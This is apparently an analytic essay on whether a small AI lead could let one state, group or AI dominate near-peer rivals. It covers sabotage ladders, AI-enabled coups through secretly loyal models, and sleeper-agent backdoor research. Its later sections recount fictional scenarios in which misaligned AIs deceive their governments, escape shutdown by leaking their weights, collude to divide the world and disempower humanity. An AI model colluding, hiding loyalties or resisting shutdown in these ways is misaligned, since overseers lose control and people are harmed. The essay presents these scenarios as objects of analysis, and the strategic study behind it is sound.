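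The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could design its own applications. It could design the weapons, write the contracts and plan the factories. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the work is mental. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, administration 21–22%, and making and launching the products the remaining 31–51%.

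These figures support a large saving, but not necessarily a tenfold one. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper too. For example, an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes so much design and testing. Someone would still have to run physical tests and launches, and armed forces would have to learn to use the resulting systems.

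His argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is doubtful for a near-peer. If AI reduces the leader's costs tenfold over ten years, a follower four months behind on the same path pays only about 8% more than the leader at any moment. If the whole reduction took one year, the follower would temporarily pay a little over twice as much. A tenfold difference in cost requires a much longer lead, or a rival that can't put its AI to work.

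Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. The leader has an opening only from when its new capability is ready until the rival's countermeasure is ready. In the following examples, the leader makes a breakthrough in month 0. The rival notices any new construction after six months and needs another year to protect itself. If the breakthrough is hidden, the rival learns of it only when its own AI catches up, and then needs three months to protect itself.

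| What the leader does | Leader ready | Rival protected | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds satellites and ocean drones in three years | Month 36 | Month 18 | None |
| Builds them in one year | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Analyses data it already has, with a four-month lead | Month 2 | Month 7 | 5 months |
| Analyses data it already has, with a two-year lead | Month 2 | Month 27 | 25 months |

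The second opening disappears if the rival can also build three times as fast, because it would then be safe by month 10. The hidden breakthrough is more worrying, since even a four-month lead gives the leader time to act before the rival knows it is in danger. But better analysis would probably expose only part of an arsenal, such as the mobile launchers, and not the submarines at sea. If the opening lasted only months, the leader would have to plan, approve and launch an untested attack in that time, and governments usually take much longer to change how they fight.

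*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that states may be able to restore the balance by using the same technologies that threaten them, though it isn't yet clear how.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already held the kind of lead these arguments describe. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, about four years before its main rival, the Soviet Union, tested one in August 1949. A four-month lead in AI would give the same advantage only if weapons development ran about 12 times as fast as it did then.

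The United States spent most of those years turning the invention into a usable force. According to declassified figures, it had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 170 at the end of 1949, when the monopoly was already over. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced into western Europe.

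The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Two years later it blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded mainly by flying in supplies. American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. A few weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

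Weakness only partly explains American restraint. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not believe the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Because they never tried to use the monopoly to take control, nobody can tell whether they would have succeeded, particularly in 1949, when they had many more bombs. The case is good evidence that a government may leave such a lead unused. It is much weaker evidence about a dictator, and almost none about a misaligned AI, which wouldn't have to answer to voters.

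During its nuclear monopoly, the United States faced a Soviet Union that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI leader facing an existing arsenal would need a greater advantage than the United States had. However, an atomic bomb couldn't help anyone build the next one. If AI could design and run the factories, a leader might go from two weapons to 170 in much less than the four years the United States took. To match the American position of 1949, it would have to do so before a rival only months behind had done the same.

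## What rivals could do before a lead becomes decisive

A rival that expects the leader to overpower it could act first by sabotaging the leader's AI, joining forces with other followers, or going to war while it is still strong enough to fight. It might do this even if its fear is unjustified. Patell and Guest warn that other countries might attack the United States merely because they believed that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

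### Why a promise may not be enough

A leader that wanted to avoid a war could promise to leave its rivals alone if they let it finish its AI. Both sides might prefer this deal to fighting. But once the AI was finished, the leader would be strong enough to break its promise safely, and its rivals would know this in advance. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The leader's intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. A peaceful president may lose the next election, or may become more ambitious as the country grows stronger.

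Whether a rival acts against the leader depends on how likely it thinks domination is, how much acting would harm the rival itself, and how likely the action is to work. In an invented example, domination by the leader would be a loss of 100 for the rival. Covert sabotage would remove a fifth of the risk of domination but bring a loss of 2. If the risk is 10%, sabotage cuts the expected loss from domination from 10 to 8, which only offsets the loss from sabotage, so the rival would gain from it only if the risk were higher.

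| What the rival does | Cost to the rival | Chance that it stops the leader | Worth doing if the risk of domination exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 30 | 60% | 50% |
| All-out war | 60 | 80% | 75% |

The risk that the leader will dominate a rival depends on whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether this leader will get it, and whether it would then use it against the rival. A rival that thought each of these 70% likely, if the ones before it held, would put the risk at 34%. That would justify sabotage but not missile strikes. Patell and Guest argue that the leader only has to reassure a rival enough to keep it from starting a war, not prove itself harmless.

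*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that an AGI race is less stable than a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives because it can retaliate. In the model's AGI race, if the follower waits, the leader either controls its AGI and dominates the follower, or loses control and ruins both countries. But the model assumes that AGI brings absolute domination in every field. That is doubtful against a follower with nuclear weapons and AI almost as good as the leader's, so waiting may be safer than the model implies.

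### Sabotage and the threat of it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would stand by while a rival raced to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect other states to disable such a project, and think that a state that foresaw this would be less inclined to attempt one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

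1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages and hacking their phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

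Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A leader could try to protect its data centre by building it deep underground, but insiders and hackers could still reach it. Construction could also take three to five times as long as usual and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows that the other is ready to carry it out and what steps it would take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. AI projects also have to stay vulnerable, so states could agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes. Inspections would help rivals tell a bid for superintelligence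 from an ordinary chatbot service. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify one another's conduct.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and the state making the threat can tell when that has happened. Hendrycks has proposed using thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help as the trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A leader could also reach that point gradually. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, and no percentage would obviously justify an attack.

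Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, but MIRI sees a circular problem. A state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without them it may not know when to carry out the threat. It might avoid this problem by threatening something easy to find, such as the leader's wider economy, but that would be far more dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a leader could hide its data centres or spread its training over many sites. A foreign government might struggle to assess even a project in plain view. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. Training AI is normal behaviour, unlike firing missiles at data centres. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

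Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a vague red line can still work. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. If a state is unsure where the line is, its rivals can clarify the line through talks or minor sabotage. They also expect governments to become more willing to disrupt AI projects as they grasp the danger.

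This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about visibility. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a company could automate its research without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. That makes the buildings easy to find, but it doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

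David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. A rival with good spies could respond in that time, but one that still had to negotiate its first inspection might not have enough time.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, another difficulty is that developers' security must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Security may meet both conditions today, but a developer that tightened it against criminals would also make its rivals more nervous.

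### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage may only slow the leader down. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a version from before the damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a state that thought it was competing for control of the world.

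However, a delay helps a close follower much more than a distant one. If each successful attack sets the leader back six weeks, it takes three attacks to erase a four-month lead and about 18 to erase a two-year lead. The follower doesn't have to stop the leader's project if it can delay it long enough to catch up. Stealing the leader's model could close the gap in a single night. But the leader can also sabotage the follower, and if each side delays the other by six weeks, the gap stays the same.

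Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI progress on both sides rather than halt it, and they see this as an advantage. They worry that AI projects may become hard to hack or sabotage covertly. States would then be able to threaten each other only with missiles, and a crisis could escalate very quickly. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could make projects this secure even if nobody wanted to end the standoff.

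### Coalitions of followers

Rivals could also combine their efforts. In Kokotajlo's model of secret ideas, a leader has 300 secrets and each of its ten rivals has 100. If any four rivals shared their secrets, they would have 400 between them and overtake the leader.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that such coalitions leak and are hard to hold together. Each new member brings ideas, but also more people who might leak the coalition's shared ideas. If each member has a 10% chance of leaking everything in a given year, a coalition of four has a 34% chance of a leak and a coalition of ten has a 65% chance. After a leak from the coalition of four, the leader would have 700 secrets to the coalition's 400, a lead of 300. Before the coalition formed, the leader was only 200 ahead of each member. The leader could also tempt one member away with early access to its AI.

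Christiano answered that the world economy already works as a coalition through trade. Customers can benefit from a company's chips without knowing how it makes them, so thousands of firms can use one another's discoveries without a treaty. A project that kept its technology to itself would have to outpace all of them together.

His answer is persuasive about a leader that refuses to trade. But the leading AI companies sell access to their models while keeping their methods secret, so they belong to the trading economy too. That economy would work against a leader only if somebody shut the leader out of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade of that length could erase a leader's four-month lead, but governments would have to organise it and persuade companies to give up a large customer. Trade also doesn't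 determine which countries would fight if the leader attacked one of them.

### Preventive war

States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes gone to war to stop it. In the nuclear era, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

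Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also be unable to destroy the rival's programme. And a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

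Openness can therefore prevent a war or help cause one. Rivals can relax if inspectors find that the leader's research is progressing at its usual pace. But if inspectors find thousands of AI systems designing their own successors, rivals may conclude that they have only weeks left to act.

The country most likely to attack may be one far behind the leader rather than the closest follower. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. A follower that expects to catch up in four months would do better to wait. Even if several near-peers could check one another, a nuclear-armed country could still be far behind them all.

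### What a leader could offer

Patell and Guest show that spending money in advance does little to make a leader's promise not to dominate its rivals more believable. A government that planned to break the promise would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one would, so it would spend the money just as readily. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in their model it must be at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination.

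They consider a range of measures that the United States could take. These differ in how much a rival could verify:

| Measure | What a rival could check | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | What officials say, and whether they keep saying it | Whether they would still mean it with overwhelming power |
| A stronger role for Congress before a first strike | The text of the law | Whether a president would obey it or use covert action instead |
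| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the rules that developers write for their AI | The published rules | Whether the AI follows them, and whether a secret model exists |
| Chips that block dangerous uses | Declared chips, once the technology exists | Undeclared chips, and weapons that come from ordinary research |
| Chips held in another country, which could seize or destroy them | Their number and location | Whether losing them would hurt enough |
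| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The weapons that inspectors examine | Other weapons, and whether the owner could fake an attack |

Patell and Guest also discuss systems that would automatically disable some of a country's own data centres or weapons if it struck first. Both sides would have to trust the sensors, since a false alarm could disarm a country that had not attacked.

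Laws and the location of chips are the easiest things to verify, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore the law or take the chips back by force. Limits on the AI itself would be more useful but are much harder to check. Developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse certain requests, and anyone with its trained parameters can cheaply remove the refusals. A rival would also have to be sure there were no other powerful models it didn't know about.

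A follower that is close behind can accept a weaker promise, because it needs protection only until it catches up. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could get its deposit back a fixed time after its AI reached a certain level, which would give others time to catch up. If a follower were four months behind, holding the deposit for a year might be enough. But a year could be far too short if the leader's research accelerated and the follower's did not.

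### The talks between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these dangers. Their officials talked about AI during trade negotiations in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

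On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected America and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The details of an incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi called for closer coordination on safety, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

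That was the position on 21 November 2026. An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI broke into Chinese government computers without orders. It would do less to prevent a deliberate attempt to pull ahead, because the reported terms include no inspections and no limits on development. The talks are supposed to ease fears about the gap between the two countries, but the United States is also tightening its restrictions on chip sales to China, which may widen that gap.

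### What a close follower can do

Most of these responses are easier for a rival whose AI is nearly as strong as the leader's. A follower four months behind can use its own AI to analyse what its spies collect, and its engineers can study their own system to estimate what the leader's next one will do. It is therefore more likely to recognise a dangerous threshold than a country that has built nothing similar. It also has less reason to take desperate measures. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that states should fear the gap in capability. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other.

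According to the same comment, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if research sped up, and a follower that looked close could then find it harder to respond. In the earlier example of a fourfold speed-up, testers would still measure a four-month lag when the follower was really 16 months from catching up. The follower's spies might know the real gap, but its government would have to persuade allies and voters to risk a war over a rival that seemed only slightly ahead. A near-peer therefore has a good chance of stopping a leader that progresses steadily, but a much worse chance if the leader's research has sped up in secret.

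## Routes to power that do not require defeating rivals

A rival with nearly equal AI can block a leader only if the leader has to overcome that rival. Two routes could give someone lasting control while such rivals still exist. Someone who wants to rule their own country doesn't need to defeat foreign militaries. And two AI systems that would both lose from a war might agree to divide the world between them.

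### Seizing one's own government

Anyone who wants to seize power needs the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and technicians, all of whom can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy (Davidson also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only their leader. The head of an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few executives and officials could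 keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while their opponents had only weaker ones.

These methods could also be combined. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about an American AI company and its Chinese rival, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out that if a company's rules tell its AI to obey the chief executive, that person could order the current models to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. The order would probably be legal, so even a model trained to obey the law might carry it out. Governments and armies could then adopt the new models without knowing whom they served.

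There is some experimental evidence that developers can hide behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The models kept doing this after standard safety training. But reacting to a date is much simpler than secretly serving someone for years while suspicious experts run tests. A military coup that relied on such a model would also need machines that can do the work of soldiers, and today's armies still consist mostly of people.

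Someone plotting a coup would also have to trust the AI. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that somebody who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned AI could seize power for itself. In *AI 2027*, several people at OpenBrain consider a coup, but they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Better alignment would reduce the fear of betrayal by the AI, and so make a coup more tempting. It would also let developers train AI to obey the law, stay out of constitutional crises and refuse to secretly change a successor's loyalties, though whether they would do so depends on who gives the orders.

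Foreign developers with nearly equal AI offer little protection against a domestic seizure of power. Someone plotting one in Washington needs better AI than the American courts, police and opposition have, however good China's AI is. A company could be level with its Chinese rival and still be far ahead of everyone who might stop it at home.

A close foreign rival could make seizing power easier. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, is secretly misaligned. The committee that oversees it gives it more authority, partly because China is only a few months behind. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup immediately, but people might still switch it off, so it gains influence gradually by advising and lobbying officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the scenario would be plausible even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This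 is hard to believe, since thousands of lobbyists already compete in Washington and none controls the government. Agent-5's main advantage is that it advises most senior officials at once. If they took advice from several companies' AI systems, it would have much more trouble gaining control.

### Small groups that took over large ones

Kokotajlo also uses history to support his claim that small groups can gain control of large ones. He had heard Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts express the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. In response, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) offers three conquests of the early sixteenth century as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and overthrew the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire with fewer than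 200 and overthrew it. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade for Portugal. Portugal was a small country with no obvious technological advantage over India or the Middle East.

Most of the fighting in Mexico was between local peoples. Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army were local allies, and that after defeating the Aztecs he immediately sent similar armies against neighbouring states. Suppose five kingdoms each have 19% of a region's military strength and a newcomer has 5%. The newcomer can't defeat any kingdom alone, but if it persuades two to join it, the alliance has 43% and can overwhelm a third kingdom. The kingdoms' near-equal strength doesn't protect them, because the newcomer can turn them against each other.

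The best-known objection to these examples is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso conquered much less than the others, which makes his the weakest example of a takeover. He took ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, so merchants could still carry spices through the Red Sea.

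Another problem is that much of the written record comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and belittle the indigenous people. They may also give the Spaniards too much credit for what their allies did. If the Aztecs' enemies were mainly fighting their own war with some Spanish help, then a large coalition defeated the empire, and the surprise is that the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies.

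Kokotajlo also chose expeditions that succeeded, but estimating how often small groups win requires counting the failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

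The conquests show that a conqueror needn't start with more power than everyone else, but they are less informative about a world of near-peers. The Aztecs had never seen horses or steel swords and knew little about what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. A government with AI nearly as good as the plotter's could ask it what the plotter was trying to do, and so could each of the plotter's potential allies.

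### Rival companies and state control

Competition between companies in the same country could make a coup harder. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's robots, and one company's robots are secretly loyal to its chief executive. Those robots would have to fight the other three quarters. If every robot ran that company's model, none would be left to resist. The suppliers would have to be truly independent, though. Having four suppliers would give little protection if one company's AI guarded the network that controlled all the robots.

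Rival companies are much less of an obstacle to a head of government, who may be able to merge them. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the American government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders don't go to court, because they get positions in the merged project.

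*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a scenario with an even closer race. Three American companies begin 2027 within a month of one another. By the end of November, one of them has no near-peers left, though no one has defeated the other two. It has absorbed one, and the government has made the other sell it most of its computing power.

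These takeovers are fictional, although the Defense Production Act is a real law. In 2026 the American government buys AI from several developers and tests models through CAISI, but neither arrangement lets it decide what a company trains or whose instructions a model follows.

If a state took over a developer, the company's executives would find it harder to turn the AI against the government, but the government's leaders would find it easier to turn the AI against everyone else. *AI 2027* describes a committee meant to limit this danger, made up of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and each member can read everything the others ask the AI to do. This makes it difficult for one member to plot against the rest, but it doesn't prevent a plan that they all support. In the story, the members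 release a superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. They give both parties equal help in the next election, partly because a member might expose them if they favored one.

Controlling one state is far from controlling the world. A new American dictator would control about a quarter of world output and would face the same Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons as an elected president. To dominate other countries, the dictator would have to disarm them or outgrow them economically. But the dictator's rule at home might be permanent, because an AI security service would have no officers who could change sides. Nobody in the country could then stop a long and expensive effort to pull ahead of other countries.

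### Deals between AI systems

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between an American AI and a Chinese one, and the 2026 scenario adds a third party. In each case the AI systems design a successor called Consensus-1 to enforce the terms, and governments accept it as part of a peace treaty.

| Scenario | AI systems that make the deal | What they agree | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
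| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Consensus-1 will pursue both systems' goals | It kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4, which serves its American controllers, and DeepCent-2, which is misaligned | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest | They survive under a world government that the United States controls |
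| 2026 scenario | Elara-3, which serves the United States, and Agent-4 and Deep-2, which are misaligned | Deep-2 gets 50% of space, and the others get 25% each | They survive under a world government led by the United States but lose three quarters of space |

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China has AI nearly as strong as the United States', but that AI isn't loyal to China. DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government, and agrees to let the United States overthrow that government in return for a slightly larger share of space. Two years later, China's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress protests, and the government falls. The result is a singleton, formed without any country defeating another in a war. A government that cannot tell whether its AI is loyal may therefore get no protection from having one nearly as strong as its rival's.

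In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-4 expects its operators to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with DeepCent's AI. It then publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that have no comparable AI, and more than a dozen accept. The two misaligned systems estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they know that the American AI will soon overtake them. They use the threat of a takeover to bargain, whereas a weaker AI in that position might attempt one too early.

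AI Futures Project explains that systems with a 10% chance of winning a war end up with three quarters of space because their stronger rival, Elara-3, wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it serves, dislikes risk. Suppose Elara-3 values human survival at 100 and the whole of space at 10. If it fights and has a 90% chance of winning, the expected value is 99, before subtracting anything for the people who die in the war. If it gives up three quarters of space and everyone lives, the value is 102.5, so it prefers the smaller share even though it would probably win a war.

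Kokotajlo finds these events a little too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in his group's war games. He also admits a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 lets its operators shut it down without a fight. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out loyal. None of this is evidence that real AI systems would make such a deal. The scenarios are useful mainly because they make the necessary conditions explicit.

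### What would make a deal binding

AI systems that made a deal would face the same problem as governments, since either side might break its promise once it was strong enough. In *AI 2027*, the systems solve this by jointly designing their own replacement, Consensus-1, to put the treaty ahead of any later order. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these at the same rate.

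A country that breaks the deal halfway through has to fight both its rival and the part of its own computing power that already runs Consensus-1. Suppose that only the number of chips matters. The table compares a leader that starts with 60% of the two countries' chips with one that starts with 83%, which matches OpenBrain's five-to-one advantage over DeepCent.

| Share of chips replaced | Chips for and against a leader that starts with 60% | Chips for and against a leader that starts with 83% |
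|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 to 40 | 83 to 17 |
| 10% | 54 to 46 | 75 to 25 |
| 30% | 42 to 58 | 58 to 42 |
| 50% | 30 to 70 | 42 to 58 |

The 60% leader loses its majority once the two sides have replaced about 17% of their chips, while the 83% leader keeps its majority until they have replaced 40%. A close follower is therefore safe much sooner than a distant one. The follower could also ask the leader to replace its most important chips first.

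The agreement depends on whether both sides can check what Consensus-1 will do. Developers can't yet verify the goals of their own models, let alone those of a superintelligence that a rival helped design. Even the AI systems in the 2026 scenario are not fully sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1. If governments could check an AI's goals well enough to trust Consensus-1, they could use the same method for a treaty of their own.

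The two sides also need a way to keep the deal in force while factories make the new chips, which takes almost a year in the 2026 scenario. Until then, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is off, but they can't be sure they have found them all. *AI 2027* suggests that a few hidden ones might not matter at first, because a country that secretly kept 5% of its computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast. A year of economic disruption might end such a deal before anyone cheated.

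### Whether AI systems can be kept from colluding

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from conspiring in this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that successful collusion is hard to establish, and that developers can make it harder by using many systems with different designs, training and roles, and by limiting how they communicate. Developers could ask several systems the same question and reward any that exposed another's deception. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, applies this to AI systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Drexler concludes that people could safely use superintelligent systems to work on AI safety, even without trusting any one of them.

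A variety of AI systems can make a plot easier to expose, as with early takeover attempts. Copies of one model would all make the same decision about whether to report the plot, but different systems might decide independently, and only one has to report it.

Yudkowsky replied that even different systems would not make their decisions independently. If 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps one that nobody had thought to block. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate only with those it expected to do the same. People could not join such an agreement, because they can't predict an AI's reasoning well enough to know whether it would keep its word.

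Others in the discussion thought an AI might just as easily side with people against another AI. One argued that two AIs with different long-term plans for the universe are bound to become enemies, so any alliance between them would be temporary. But the AIs could prefer splitting the universe evenly to fighting a war that destroyed both, or to letting people switch them both off, and a temporary alliance might last long enough for them to disempower humanity.

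Drexler objected that Yudkowsky was dismissing a promising approach without anything close to a proof. Yudkowsky did not expect a proof, and granted that people might get fairly weak AI systems not to cooperate. But he repeated his objection from *AGI Ruin* that weak systems would not stop somebody else's stronger one. Drexler answered that weak systems could be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences even if they were limited in other ways, so people could use them to build strong physical defences before the more dangerous AI arrived. The dispute again depends on whether owners of weaker systems would secure enough targets in time.

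Another participant found Drexler convincing when a designer can carefully set up a large group of systems, but expected two unrestricted systems to become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. The imagined deals between the United States and China are close to the second case because only two or three systems take part, they can contact one another in secret, and no designer controls them all. Drexler's methods would be easier to apply inside one company, where the developer chooses the models and can read their messages. Two governments could apply them only if each let outsiders inspect its most secret AI, or at least used several different models to monitor that AI itself.

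## How much delay and choice of uses a small lead allows

A developer that wants its models to monitor one another, as Drexler suggests, needs time to build and test the monitoring system before relying on it. A lead can provide breathing room, which is the time a leader can spend on caution before a rival catches up. A lead also gives the leader some control over what people do with the strongest AI. While nobody else has an equal system, the leader can practise selective deployment (or picky deployment), limiting its system to a few chosen tasks or users. For example, it might let software companies use a new model to repair their code and refuse everyone else.

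When rivals are nearly as strong, the leader has less time to delay and less choice about how to use its AI. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and spends three extra months testing each model before it starts on the next, while its rival does no extra testing. After the first model, the leader is one month ahead. After the second, it is two months behind, and its less careful rival is building the strongest AI. The former leader can still test its own models for as long as it likes, but this no longer delays the most dangerous ones.

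This assumes that testing delays research. If the leader instead tests a finished model while training the next one, it loses three months of sales but stays four months ahead in research. Delaying a release therefore shortens the lead much less than delaying training. It also protects people less, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company, or help build a more dangerous successor, before its release.

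A leader acting alone can delay the strongest AI by only about the length of its lead. If the company in the example stopped work altogether, its rival would reach the same point four months later, or slightly later if the rival had been copying the leader's methods.

How long a leader can delay depends on its closest rival, but how long its refusal to allow a use matters depends on the closest developer willing to allow that use. Suppose the leader won't let customers use its model to break into computers. Its closest rival, four months behind, also refuses, but a third developer, eight months behind, publishes an open-weight model that will do it. The leader's refusal then matters for eight months. Rivals have less effect on the useful work a leader chooses to do. If it uses its best model to find and repair software flaws, the repairs remain when others catch up.

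### Why a small gap leaves little room for caution

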